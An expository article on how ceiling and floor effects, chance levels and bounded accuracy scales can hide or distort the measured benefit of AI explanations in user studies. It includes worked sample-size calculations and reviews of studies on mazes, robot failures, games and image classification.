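# Ceiling and floor effects in experiments on AI explanations

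## What explanation experiments measure, and what ceilings and floors are

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. An explanation interface is the part of a system that shows a person some reason for an output, such as a sentence, a highlighted patch of an image or a path drawn on a map. Researchers usually test whether such an interface helps by running experiments that compare people who see explanations with people who do not. This comparison can fail if the test problems are so easy that nearly everyone solves them unaided, or so hard that nearly everyone fails, because the two groups then score about the same however useful the explanations are. A ceiling effect occurs when scores cluster near the top of the scale, and a floor effect occurs when they cluster near the bottom.

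### The basic experiment

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) simulated a household robot that has to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Sometimes the robot stops partway, and an onlooker with no training in robotics has to guess why. The explanation interface displays a sentence such as "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view", which gives the onlooker a fair idea of how to help.

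To test whether such sentences help, an experimenter needs a set of test problems, called items, a score, and at least two conditions. Das and colleagues had thirty items, one for each pairing of five objects with six causes of failure. The control condition is the group or phase without explanations, and researchers compare the explanation condition with it. Their robot study had both kinds of control. Every participant first diagnosed six failures without explanations. Participants then diagnosed twelve more, with one group still receiving no explanations and four other groups reading sentences that differed in content. The score was the improvement between the two phases in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong attributions and missed ones. Groups whose sentences mentioned the robot's surroundings, such as the hidden carton, improved more at naming the cause than the group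 without explanations.

That last group was needed even though all participants had already worked through six failures unaided. Participants saw their accuracy after each of the twelve later failures, so they could improve through practice alone. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

When an AI recommends an answer, researchers need to choose the control more carefully, because people may benefit from the recommendation and not from the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared three groups: one worked without AI, one received only recommendations, and one received recommendations with explanations. Only the difference between the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for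 the American defence research agency DARPA, found a number of studies that compared explanation with no explanation, but also urged researchers to describe their control conditions more fully.

### Three kinds of task

In a prediction task, people predict what an AI system will do or output. For example, a participant looks at a curve with one stretch highlighted and guesses whether the AI will label it Class A or Class B. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave this task to 200 people. Each made twenty practice guesses, with the AI's label revealed after every one, and then twenty test guesses without feedback. The experimenters hid the label during the test because participants could otherwise have copied it. The highlight showed where the distinguishing feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to inspect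 the curve.

In the second common arrangement, a participant makes a decision with advice from an AI, which they are free to follow or ignore. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which participants looked for the way out of a maze with four exits and the AI suggested one of them. One form of explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line ran through a wall, which a careful person could notice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments with this structure, on tasks including bail decisions, cancer images, loan approvals, film recommendations and the food preferences of fictional aliens.

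The robot study used a diagnosis task, in which people identify why a system failed and sometimes how to repair it. Each participant watched the robot halt at the table and named the cause. Das and colleagues scored the cause and the remedy separately. Mueller and colleagues describe a similar task, debugging, in which users correct what a program has learned, such as a music recommender's model of their taste.

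The right answer differs between these tasks, and so does the difficulty. In a prediction task, the right answer is whatever the AI outputs, including its mistakes. In a decision task, it is the true exit. Suppose an AI mistakes a photograph of a husky for a wolf. Anyone who knows dogs can identify the husky, but few people would predict the AI's error. The same photograph is therefore easy in a decision task and hard in a prediction task, so calling an item easy only makes sense for a particular task.

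### What researchers score

The most common measure of performance is accuracy, the share of items a person gets right. Experiments also measure how long people take, but Mueller and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret, because reading an explanation takes time even if it helps newcomers become competent sooner. An interface can therefore slow people down during the experiment and still be worth having.

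Experiments with AI advice often also measure overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. If the AI errs on ten items and a participant accepts eight of those answers, overreliance is 80%. Underreliance is the rejection of correct advice. Researchers need these measures because overall accuracy can hide whether participants checked the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 80%, so a participant who accepted every suggestion without looking at the maze would also have scored 80%. Overreliance distinguishes that participant from a careful one, but it uses only the questions the AI got wrong. In their experiment with easy and medium mazes, that was six of each participant's thirty test questions.

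Experiments also collect ratings of how far participants trust the system or how satisfying they find the explanations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which an observer can see in what people accept and reject. A person may distrust a system and rely on it anyway. Ratings are also a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy at predicting the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. So if an accuracy test was so easy that it couldn't distinguish the groups, favourable ratings cannot make up for it.

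### Ceiling, floor, headroom and chance level

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of the scale, where further improvement can't be measured. A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at the bottom, which hides differences between people or conditions. *Ceiling and Floor Effects*, a section of Cohen's (1995) textbook on experimental methods in AI, illustrates the ceiling with Mycin, an early medical program that recommended therapies. A panel of judges gave both Mycin and human experts roughly 65% of the available marks. If Mycin had been better than the experts, it could have scored higher, because 35% of the marks remained. If both had received nearly 100%, their scores would again have been equal, but nobody could have inferred that they were equally good, because even a better program could not have scored much higher than the experts.

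Headroom is the difference between the control group's score and the best possible score. It was 35 percentage points in the actual Mycin comparison and close to zero in the imagined one.

The "best possible" performance may fall short of the end of the scale, because no person or program may be able to reach that end. Cohen's other example is Phoenix, a planner that directs bulldozers against simulated fires. It took about 20 hours on average to contain a fire, and a new scheduling algorithm saved 30 minutes. But about 19 of those hours went to work that no schedule can shorten: two to notice the fire, one to choose a plan, four for the bulldozers to arrive and twelve to cut the firelines. The algorithm could therefore save at most about one hour, and it saved half of that. A perfect score may also have been out of reach in the prediction experiment of Baer and colleagues. Random wiggles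 in the curves partly masked the relevant feature, so even someone who applied the AI's rule perfectly might have missed some items.

The bottom of the scale is also seldom where it appears to be. Chance level is the score that guessing would produce on average: 25% in a maze with four exits, 50% where the answer is Class A or Class B. A group of guessers does not score zero, and so the working floor for accuracy is chance. (Guessing affects overreliance too. A person who picks one of four exits at random will land on the AI's wrong suggestion a quarter of the time.)

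Baer and colleagues varied how accurately a highlight marked the informative part of a curve. People's average accuracy fell from .690 with perfect highlights to .544 when 70% of the highlight was in the right place, and to .525 when 55% was. They ruled out a drop of .10 or more between the last two groups and took the pattern as consistent with a threshold beyond which worse explanations do no further harm. But the group at .544 was already within .05 of guessing, so a drop of .10 would have put the next group well below chance. That could happen only if the misplaced highlights systematically led people to wrong answers. A floor effect explains the lack of a larger drop at least as well as a threshold does.

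Cohen's main point is that such effects come from the choice of test problems. A control group that scores near the maximum has done very well on one particular set of problems, but this does not show great ability, because the group might do much worse on another set. The same people with the same interface could produce a clear difference on other problems.

### Why one fault goes by two names

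Papers on explanation experiments may describe the same easy test as having a ceiling effect or a floor effect, and both descriptions can be correct because they refer to different measures. If a maze is so small that everyone finds the exit unaided, accuracy is at its ceiling and errors are at their floor. Overreliance is also at its floor, because a person who has found the true exit will not accept a wrong one. The measurable gain, which is the explanation group's score minus the control group's, must then be zero.

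Cohen avoids the double naming by tying "ceiling" to good performance, whether good scores are large or small. On his usage, Phoenix approached a ceiling from above as its times fell towards 19 hours, and an overreliance of zero would be a ceiling too. Few readers will guess this from the word alone. It is safer to name the measure each time:

| Measure | Very easy items | Very hard items |
|---|---|---|
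| Accuracy | At its ceiling | At its floor |
| Errors | At their floor | Near their maximum |
| Overreliance | At its floor | High, if people copy the advice |
| Measurable gain | At its floor | At its floor |

"Very hard" here means too hard for both groups. People working alone may be unable to solve a large maze but manage it once a coloured line shows them which path to check. In that case the experiment has found a benefit, not a floor effect. When the AI gives advice, people who cannot solve the mazes may copy it instead of guessing. Their accuracy then settles near the AI's own, which was 80% in the maze studies, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. A fairly high average therefore does not prove that anyone could solve the mazes.

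### Two meanings of "no room for improvement"

When a control group performs almost perfectly, saying that the explanations had no room to improve performance can mean two things.

It may mean that the explanation has a benefit that the scale cannot measure. Suppose two people both find the exit of a small maze, one by laborious tracing and the other by following the coloured line. The explanation saved the second person effort, but both score 100% on accuracy. Or suppose the sentences about the robot teach people to consider what its camera can and cannot see. That knowledge might be valuable in a cluttered kitchen, but people would not need it to answer correctly on a test made up of obvious failures.

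It may also mean that the measure works and no benefit exists, because people need no help. If they can find the maze's exit at a glance, the coloured line tells them nothing new and saves them little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would not change overreliance in easy mazes because an explanation cannot save much effort on a task that requires little.

Both situations produce the same null result, meaning that the comparison finds no statistically significant difference. *Bounding Performance* (Cohen, 1995) describes the same ambiguity in research on classification programs. A very simple program, which sorted cases by their single most informative feature, averaged about 84% on a standard collection of datasets where the practical maximum seemed to be about 87%. Most real classification problems may be like the ones in that collection, in which case sophisticated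 programs really are only two or three points better. Or the sophisticated programs may have been at ceiling, and their advantage would be larger on harder problems. The two averages are consistent with either possibility, so deciding between them requires other evidence, such as results on harder problems.

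## How a bounded score hides a real benefit

Suppose explanations help people equally on easy and hard items. Accuracy can still rise a lot on some items and barely at all on others, because it cannot go above 100% or below 0%.

### A constant benefit on an unbounded scale

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, or p/(1−p). A person who succeeds 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below it, and has no upper or lower limit. The model places everything that affects an answer on this scale:

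log(p/(1−p)) = ability − difficulty + d

Each person has an ability, and each item has a difficulty. The last term, d, is the benefit of the explanation and is zero for people who do not see one. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so a maze may be easy because it is small or because the participants are good at mazes.

Let d be 0.8. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.23. A person with a 50% chance of success unaided has odds of 1 to 1, and the explanation raises those odds to 2.23 to 1, an accuracy of 69.0%. For a person who starts at 95%, the odds rise from 19 to about 42.3, an accuracy of only 97.7%. For a person who starts at 5%, they rise from 0.053 to 0.117, an accuracy of 10.5%.

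The same benefit therefore adds 19.0 percentage points to accuracy on the medium item, 2.7 on the easy item and 5.5 on the hard one. The hard item gains about twice as much as the easy item because the explanation moves people towards the middle of the scale, where the same benefit changes accuracy most, while on the easy item it moves them closer to the ceiling.

### How many participants the same benefit requires

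A large enough experiment can detect even a small gain. If p₁ is accuracy without explanations and p₂ is accuracy with them, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂−p₁)²

The value 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the benefit is real. The formula assumes that each participant gives one answer, independently of the others.

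For the medium item, n is 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.214) / 0.190², or about 101 people per group. For the easy item, it is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0226) / 0.0269², or about 760. The last column of the table shows what happens if a team recruits 101 people per group expecting medium items, then uses easier or harder ones.

| Item | Unaided accuracy | With explanation | Gain in points | People needed per group | Power with 101 per group |
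|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50% | 69.0% | 19.0 | 101 | 80% |
| Easy | 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 | 760 | 17% |
| Hard | 5% | 10.5% | 5.5 | 369 | 31% |

With the easy item, this team would miss a real benefit about five times out of six.

Answers also vary less near a limit. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is p(1−p), which falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.0475 at 95%. Lower variance makes a given difference easier to detect, but the difference also shrinks, because a small benefit d changes accuracy by roughly d × p(1−p). Since the sample-size formula divides the variance by the square of this gain, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/[p(1−p)], which is one reason to look for items of middling difficulty.

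Hard items are even less informative when people can guess. Suppose 5% of people can work out the exit of a maze without explanations and 10.5% can with them, and everyone else picks one of the four exits at random. Accuracy then rises only from 28.8% to 32.9%, and the experiment needs about 1,970 people per group. If people guess the same way on an easy maze, the experiment needs about 1,025 per group.

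Researchers usually give each participant several items, which reduces the number of people they need. But thirty answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of thirty people, because the thirty answers all depend on the same person's ability. If all the items are easy, each one contributes little, however many are added.

### Careless answers and lopsided scores

If 101 people in each group answer the easy item, the model predicts about five wrong answers without explanations and two or three with them. If three people in the explanation group press the wrong key, the difference disappears.

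Slips also make a benefit harder to detect, even when they affect both groups equally. Suppose 3% of people in each group answer wrongly through inattention, whatever they know. The number of people needed per group rises only from 101 to 109 for the medium item, but from 760 to about 1,400 for the easy item. On the easy item, more than half of the remaining errors in the explanation group would be slips, which no explanation of the maze could prevent.

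Scores near a ceiling also fit poorly with the assumptions behind the tests that researchers most often use. A t-test compares the means of two groups relative to the spread of their scores, and analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the comparison to more groups or more factors. Both assume that scores in each group follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and the ordinary versions also assume equal spread in every group. Near a ceiling, scores pile up at the maximum with a tail of low ones, and the better group usually has less spread because more of its scores are at the limit. The normal approximation can even produce impossible values. For 101 people with an accuracy of 97.7%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 94.8% to 100.6%.

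*Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of cognitive test scores at different ages, replaced every simulated score above 33 with 33 to show how a cap affects the spread. The cap lowered the mean and changed the median less. It also strongly distorted the variance, because variance depends on distances from the mean, which the cap had already shifted.

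### How standard tests perform in simulations

In a simulation, researchers know the true difference between the groups, so they can count how often a test finds it. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, generated pairs of groups with 50 scores per group. They kept the underlying difference constant while moving both groups towards a floor, and repeated each comparison 10,000 times with several kinds of score distribution. In most cases the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

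The choice of test affected how soon detection failed. For scores that counted successes out of seven, a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, did best. It detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a t-test on scores converted to log-odds. A trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest scores, detected it up to 50 points less often than the rank test, so discarding the scores at the limit is a poor remedy.

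A nonsignificant t-test leaves open the possibility that a difference exists, but a Bayesian t-test, which estimates how probable it is that the groups are equal, came to favour equality as the floor effect grew. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, also wrongly indicated equivalence with some distributions, though with others the margin was too narrow for them to do so. In simulated ratings, the confidence interval narrowed as it approached zero, at both the ceiling and the floor. The observed scores were almost equal in these cases, but this does not show that whatever produced them was almost equal too.

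A ceiling also makes a benefit look smaller than it is. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data* simulated experiments that measure the same people under two conditions, as a researcher might by testing participants without explanations and then with them. The simulations had 50 people and a true difference of half a standard deviation. When the two conditions had equal spread, an ordinary analysis underestimated the difference by about 14% with 10% of scores at the ceiling, 28% with 20%, and 38% with 30%. When one condition had 1.5 times the spread of the other, the underestimates were 44%, 61% and 72%.

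A ceiling can also create a false difference between two conditions with equal true means if one has a wider spread of scores, because it lowers the observed mean more in the condition with more high scores. In the same simulations, this false difference grew with the share of scores at the ceiling. Statistical models that account for the ceiling removed most of the bias.

False positives are less of a problem when the two groups have the same distribution. Šimkovic and Träuble review earlier simulations of t-tests and ANOVA on scores with a limited number of values, in which tests at the 5% level gave false positives between 2% and 5.5% of the time. One of these simulations drew samples from real coma-scale scores, which cluster at both ends of the scale. With ten people per group, the t-test was too cautious, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Rank tests are not always safer. In one simulation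 with strongly skewed scores and unequal spread, a rank test gave a significant result 49% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a t-test that allows for unequal variances. A rank test can give a significant result because the groups differ in spread, and a researcher may misread this as a difference in typical performance.

A visible ceiling does not always hide an effect. Šimkovic and Träuble discuss a 2008 experiment by Schnall, which reported that people who had read words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, and Schnall blamed a ceiling effect because many participants had given the maximum rating. One reanalysis simulated similar ratings with the original effect built in and found that a t-test would still have detected it 70% to 84% of the time. Šimkovic and Träuble ran their own simulations and also concluded that the ceiling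 was very unlikely to have hidden the effect. The proportion of top scores alone cannot show whether a ceiling hid an effect, because power also depends on effect size and sample size.

### Why explanations can seem to help more on harder tasks

In the worked example, the benefit of explanations is 0.8 log-odds at every difficulty level. But a researcher who used only the easy and medium items would find gains of 2.7 and 19.0 points, and might conclude that explanations help more on harder tasks. With only the medium and hard items, the gains would be 19.0 and 5.5 points, and the researcher might conclude the opposite.

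Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the explanation) depends on the level of another (difficulty). A significance test does not prevent the misreading. With about 158 people in each of the four groups, a test on raw accuracy would have an 80% chance of finding a significant interaction across the easy and medium items. That result would be correct about accuracy, but it would not show that the explanation improved people's understanding of the medium item more.

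Other ways of measuring the benefit rank the items differently again. The explanation removes 54% of errors on the easy item, 38% on the medium item and 6% on the hard item. But it increases correct answers by the largest factor on the hard item, where they more than double.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains when such a pattern supports a conclusion about an underlying psychological quantity. In its example, recall declines faster in one condition of a forgetting experiment than in another. The researcher wants to know about the information in memory but observes only the probability of a correct response. Loftus drew four rising curves that could relate the two. With two of the curves, information also declined faster in the first condition. With the third it declined at the same rate in both conditions, and with the fourth it declined faster in the second.

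An interaction is removable if it disappears under some change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km journey, a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while one who speeds up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, although both speed up by 10 km/h.

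No order-preserving change of scale can remove a crossover interaction. If explanations raised accuracy on hard mazes and lowered it on easy ones, any such scale would still show an improvement on the hard mazes and a decline on the easy ones. Loftus showed that when the relation between the underlying quantity and accuracy is S-shaped, as the log-odds model assumes, but its exact form is unknown, only crossover interactions support a conclusion about the underlying quantity.

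Researchers can sometimes conclude more if they know which part of the curve their scores fall on. The S-shaped curve flattens in its upper half, so equal benefits produce smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. Suppose explanations raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on hard mazes and from 85% to 95% on easy ones. The flattening shrinks the gain on easy mazes more, so it cannot explain why that gain is larger. The difference in underlying benefit must be larger than it appears from the raw scores.

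When explanations help on hard items and have no effect on easy ones, it is unclear whether a change of scale could remove the interaction. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted this pattern for overreliance in their mazes. If the effect on easy items were exactly zero, no change of scale could turn it into a benefit, so the interaction would not be removable. But Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a nonsignificant result cannot establish that an effect is exactly zero, especially near a ceiling, where the test has little power. In the worked example, the underlying benefits on the medium and easy items are equal, but separate experiments with 101 people per group would give a significant benefit on the medium item and a nonsignificant one on the easy item about two times in three.

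Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to every effect in a design with two factors at two levels each. The analysis reports an effect for each factor and one for their interaction, and they argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the easy and medium example, the ANOVA contrasts are about 37 points for difficulty, 11 for the explanation and 8 for the interaction. If explanations help at both levels of difficulty, the interaction will always be smaller than the effect of the explanation, because the interaction is half the difference between the two gains and the effect of the explanation is half their sum.

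Larger designs offer a further check. Loftus gives hypothetical figures that could come from an experiment with three sizes of maze and three amounts of explanation:

| Maze | No explanation | Short explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Large | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that, on some scale, maze size and explanation each add a fixed amount to the score. A small maze with a short explanation scores higher than a medium maze with a full one (70% versus 65%), and a medium maze with no explanation scores higher than a large maze with a short one (45% versus 35%). If we add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, a small maze with no explanation must score higher than a large maze with a full one. It actually scores lower (50% versus 55%), so no change of scale can make the benefit constant,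 even though no crossover occurs. These figures violate a condition that mathematicians call double cancellation.

Few researchers seem to know about the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues found no mention of removable interactions in 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks. They also showed plots of invented results to 100 psychology students and academics, and only four correctly recognised the removable interaction. Of 66 significant interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging*, they classed only four as nonremovable, two of them by visual inspection because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. Their examples include response times as well as accuracy, so measuring speed instead of accuracy does not avoid the problem. Even far from any limit, equal differences in time may correspond to unequal differences in how efficiently people process information.

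Percentage points are still the right scale for some purposes. A hospital deciding where to install an explanation interface may care only about how many mistakes it prevents. If the mistakes are equally serious, preventing 19 in every 100 cases is better than preventing three. The scale becomes a problem when a researcher infers from the number of mistakes how much people understood, or expects the same gain on items of a different difficulty.

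## Studies in which people did well without the explanation

Researchers who find no benefit from an explanation sometimes conclude that their task was too easy or too familiar. The control group's scores can support this claim if they are close to the maximum. Without such scores, a ceiling effect is only one of several possible reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues included easy mazes on purpose, but other researchers discovered only after the experiment that people could manage without help.

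### Noughts and crosses

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn a game better when they can read a program's learned strategy. The program, MIPlain, learned rules for winning noughts and crosses. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and an opponent can block only one per turn. The researchers turned these rules into short texts and marked-up pictures of the board.

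Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions: five that they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions and took a second test on rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone learned which move was correct, but only the explanation group saw the reasons, so the experiment measured what the explanations added to practice.

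Ai and colleagues ran separate trials with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They found no consistent effect in any of the three. Most participants had done reasonably well on the first test, and the researchers thought the adults' experience with the game had left less room for improvement. They attributed the pupils' results to limited attention and an overwhelming amount of information. They also blamed the complexity of the explanations.

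The ceiling effect was proposed after these trials to account for their results. Ai and colleagues report neither sample sizes nor scores for the trials, so a "reasonable" first score could as easily be 60% as 95%. If the explanations were too complex, adults with plenty of room to improve might also have gained nothing.

### The same game in disguise

Ai and colleagues redesigned the materials to make prior experience less useful. In their Island Game, players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and each territory carries symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three copies of the same resource. The underlying game is still noughts and crosses, with the islands representing three of its eight winning lines and the resources the other five. The redesign drew on psychological research showing that people can transfer a known solution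 once they recognise an analogy, but are less likely to recognise it when the two problems look different.

The researchers recruited 90 workers from Mechanical Turk. To account for any remaining ceiling effect, they compared only people whose first-test scores were within one standard deviation of the average, which left 29 people in each group. In positions winnable in two moves, the groups scored about the same on the first test, and the explanation group did better on the second (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. In three-move positions, the groups again had similar first-test scores, but the explanation group got worse after reading the explanations (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, because only the harm would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, which would lower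 the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the length of the three-move rule, which has seven clauses written out in full. Participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested that online workers could take in about two clauses and students about four, so people probably learned only part of the rule. The researchers argue that applying the rule for one-move wins takes as much mental effort as finding the win directly.

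A ceiling could also explain the null result on one-move wins. Selecting people near the average removes a ceiling only if the average is well below the maximum. If most people found four or five of the five one-move wins, a perfect score would be close to average.

The benefit in two-move positions is consistent with the idea that familiarity had hidden an effect in the original trials, but does not confirm it, because the researchers changed the game and screened the participants at the same time. The new results also suggest another reason for the earlier ones. If explanations help in some positions and harm in others, the effects may largely cancel in a total score. A ceiling would not have hidden the harm, since people who start near the top can still score much lower. A further experiment with students at the University of Bamberg could not settle the matter because, after dropouts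 and screening, it compared only two people without explanations to seven with them.

### Breast cancer cells and seagulls

A team at Oregon State University misjudged the difficulty of a task with pictures. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the team's account of several years' work, describes XNN, a method that condenses what an image-classifying network has learned into a few visual features and then highlights each one on the image.

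In one experiment, people sorted breast cancer cells into four categories. The team thought explanations might help because they expected the task to be hard for anyone without expertise in molecular biology. But after a brief learning period, participants did almost as well as the networks, and the explanations did not improve their performance.

The evidence for a ceiling is better here than in the noughts-and-crosses trials, because the team observed high performance during the experiment. But the team gives no accuracy figures or sample size, so readers cannot calculate how much scores could have improved. People who matched the networks would be at a ceiling only if the networks were close to the best possible score.

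The same method did help people distinguish five visually similar types of seagull, raising their accuracy from 56% to 72%. (The team calls this gain of 16 percentage points a 28% improvement, relative to the starting score.) In log-odds, the gain is about 0.70. If people could already classify 95% of the cells correctly, an equal gain in log-odds would raise their accuracy to only 97.5%.

The team concluded that explanations can improve people's performance much only when the task is difficult enough for them, and that such tasks are hard to find. Its members knew image recognition well but still misjudged the difficulty. They may have judged it by the subject, since cancer cells sound more technical than seagulls, but participants only had to tell pictures apart, which may not have required any biology.

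A better check is to measure what people can do unaided. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier studies and compares the information in explanations with participants' performance without them. When people judged the sentiment of texts, the explanations added almost nothing to what they could do unaided, so the small improvement was unsurprising. When people tried to detect deception, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper recommends piloting a task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what people lack.

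The Oregon State team also warns about tests in which people predict a network's output. People learn visual categories quickly and can often classify an image themselves. If the network is accurate too, their answers will match its output whether or not they understand how it works. The team therefore suggests asking people to predict the outputs of several networks with different levels of performance, so that they need to know more than the correct category to do well.

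### Learning during the session

As the cell experiment shows, a task that is hard at first may become easier because participants learn from feedback and from seeing many similar items. In the log-odds model, this learning counts as an increase in ability.

In the earlier worked example, an explanation raised accuracy on the medium item from 50% to 69.0%. If practice first adds 2 log-odds to everyone's ability, people without explanations reach 88.1% and people with them reach 94.3%. The gain shrinks from 19.0 points to 6.2, although the explanation is as useful as before. An experiment with one answer per person would then need about 326 people in each group, instead of 101, to detect the gain.

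A short pilot is misleading when participants improve with practice. A team that tests only the first few items will measure beginners' accuracy and may judge the task hard enough, but participants in the full experiment could spend most of their time near the ceiling. The order of the answers also matters, because an average over the whole session mixes early items, where participants had room to improve, with later ones, where they had little.

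Explanations may also help people learn faster without changing how well they eventually perform. Suppose a group given explanations masters the cells after ten examples, and a group without them does so after thirty. A test after forty examples would show no difference between the groups. Feedback makes this more likely, because the control group can work out much of what the explanations contain from the correct answers. Both groups in the noughts-and-crosses trials received such feedback, as did every group in the robot study of Das and colleagues.

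### High scores in recent studies

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision alone, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then decided again. One of the explanations contained a hidden attention test, which many participants missed. On that item, every participant's first choice had been correct and the AI had agreed with it, so accuracy was at ceiling before they saw the explanation.

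People were significantly more accurate with the AI than alone, so the ceiling did not extend to the whole task set. But the researchers had placed the attention test where nobody needed an explanation, so we can learn little from the missed test about how closely people read explanations when they are unsure. Participants took only about 54% as long when the AI agreed with them, and the researchers ask whether people study explanations only when they hope to learn something new.

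High scores can also be mistaken for evidence that an explanation helped. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates used an interface that explains the internal workings of language models. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The researchers took the small gap as a sign that the interface had helped novices to catch up, but easy questions would produce the same pattern. The study compared people with different levels of experience, so it cannot show what novices would have scored without the explanations. The researchers also found no significant correlation between experience and correctness (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), but with 18 people, a true correlation of that size would reach significance only about one time in five.

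*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations, "placebic" ones with no useful content, and no explanations. The actionable explanations significantly improved users' scores, but the groups did not differ significantly in their survey ratings. As one possible reason for this null result, the authors speculate that highly skilled users would find the explanation obvious from the AI's solution, while the solution might be too complex to explain properly to unskilled users. This resembles what Ai and colleagues said about adults and pupils. Here, though, the null result concerns ratings, and the improved scores show that users still had room to improve on the performance measure.

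In other recent experiments with language models, people scored well below the maximum. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They scored 48.5% when they saw only a model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. The model alone scored 60%, so participants could not have reached 72.5% by copying its answers.

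Explanations do not always raise accuracy, even when people have room to improve. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A ceiling effect cannot explain the small gain, because on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had generated, accuracy was 46% without explanations and 47% with them, no better than guessing between yes and no.

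### Removing familiarity in advance

Some researchers design their materials so that participants cannot rely on what they already know. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed people a simulated robot that failed to make coffee. Because participants might have worked out the cause from common sense, the researchers invented recipes with ingredients such as lava and changed the recipe between tasks. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, from four options each, so random guessing would be correct one time in 16.

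The 33 people in the control group watched a video and saw four snapshots of the robot's progress, and they identified the cause 26.5% of the time. Another 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of the scene the robot would have needed to act correctly, and they were right 64.9% of the time. The gain was significant in all four scenarios, including one in which only one person in the control group found the answer.

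Control scores on the invented recipes left ample room for improvement. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the pictures came close to showing the answer. Participants could compare the two scenes and look for what had moved or disappeared. Baer and colleagues also chose a task in which people had no relevant knowledge, but they acknowledge that such control has a drawback, since real AI systems are usually more complex and real explanations may contain other kinds of error.

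## Experiments that varied task difficulty on purpose

Researchers who measure whether people rely on AI appropriately often ignore task difficulty, as Raees and Papangelis note in their review. Two experiments that did vary it had opposite results. In one, explanations reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes and made no detectable difference on easier ones. In the other, where people guessed professions from short biographies, explanations reduced overreliance on the easiest items, and the benefit disappeared as the items got harder.

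### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 340 people online for their main experiment. Everyone saw the AI's suggested exit in each maze, and half also saw a coloured path leading to it. The half who saw no path were the control condition. In each half, 85 people worked on both easy mazes (10×10 squares) and medium mazes (25×25), and the other 85 worked only on hard mazes (50×50). The researchers had screened the mazes by giving them to people without AI.

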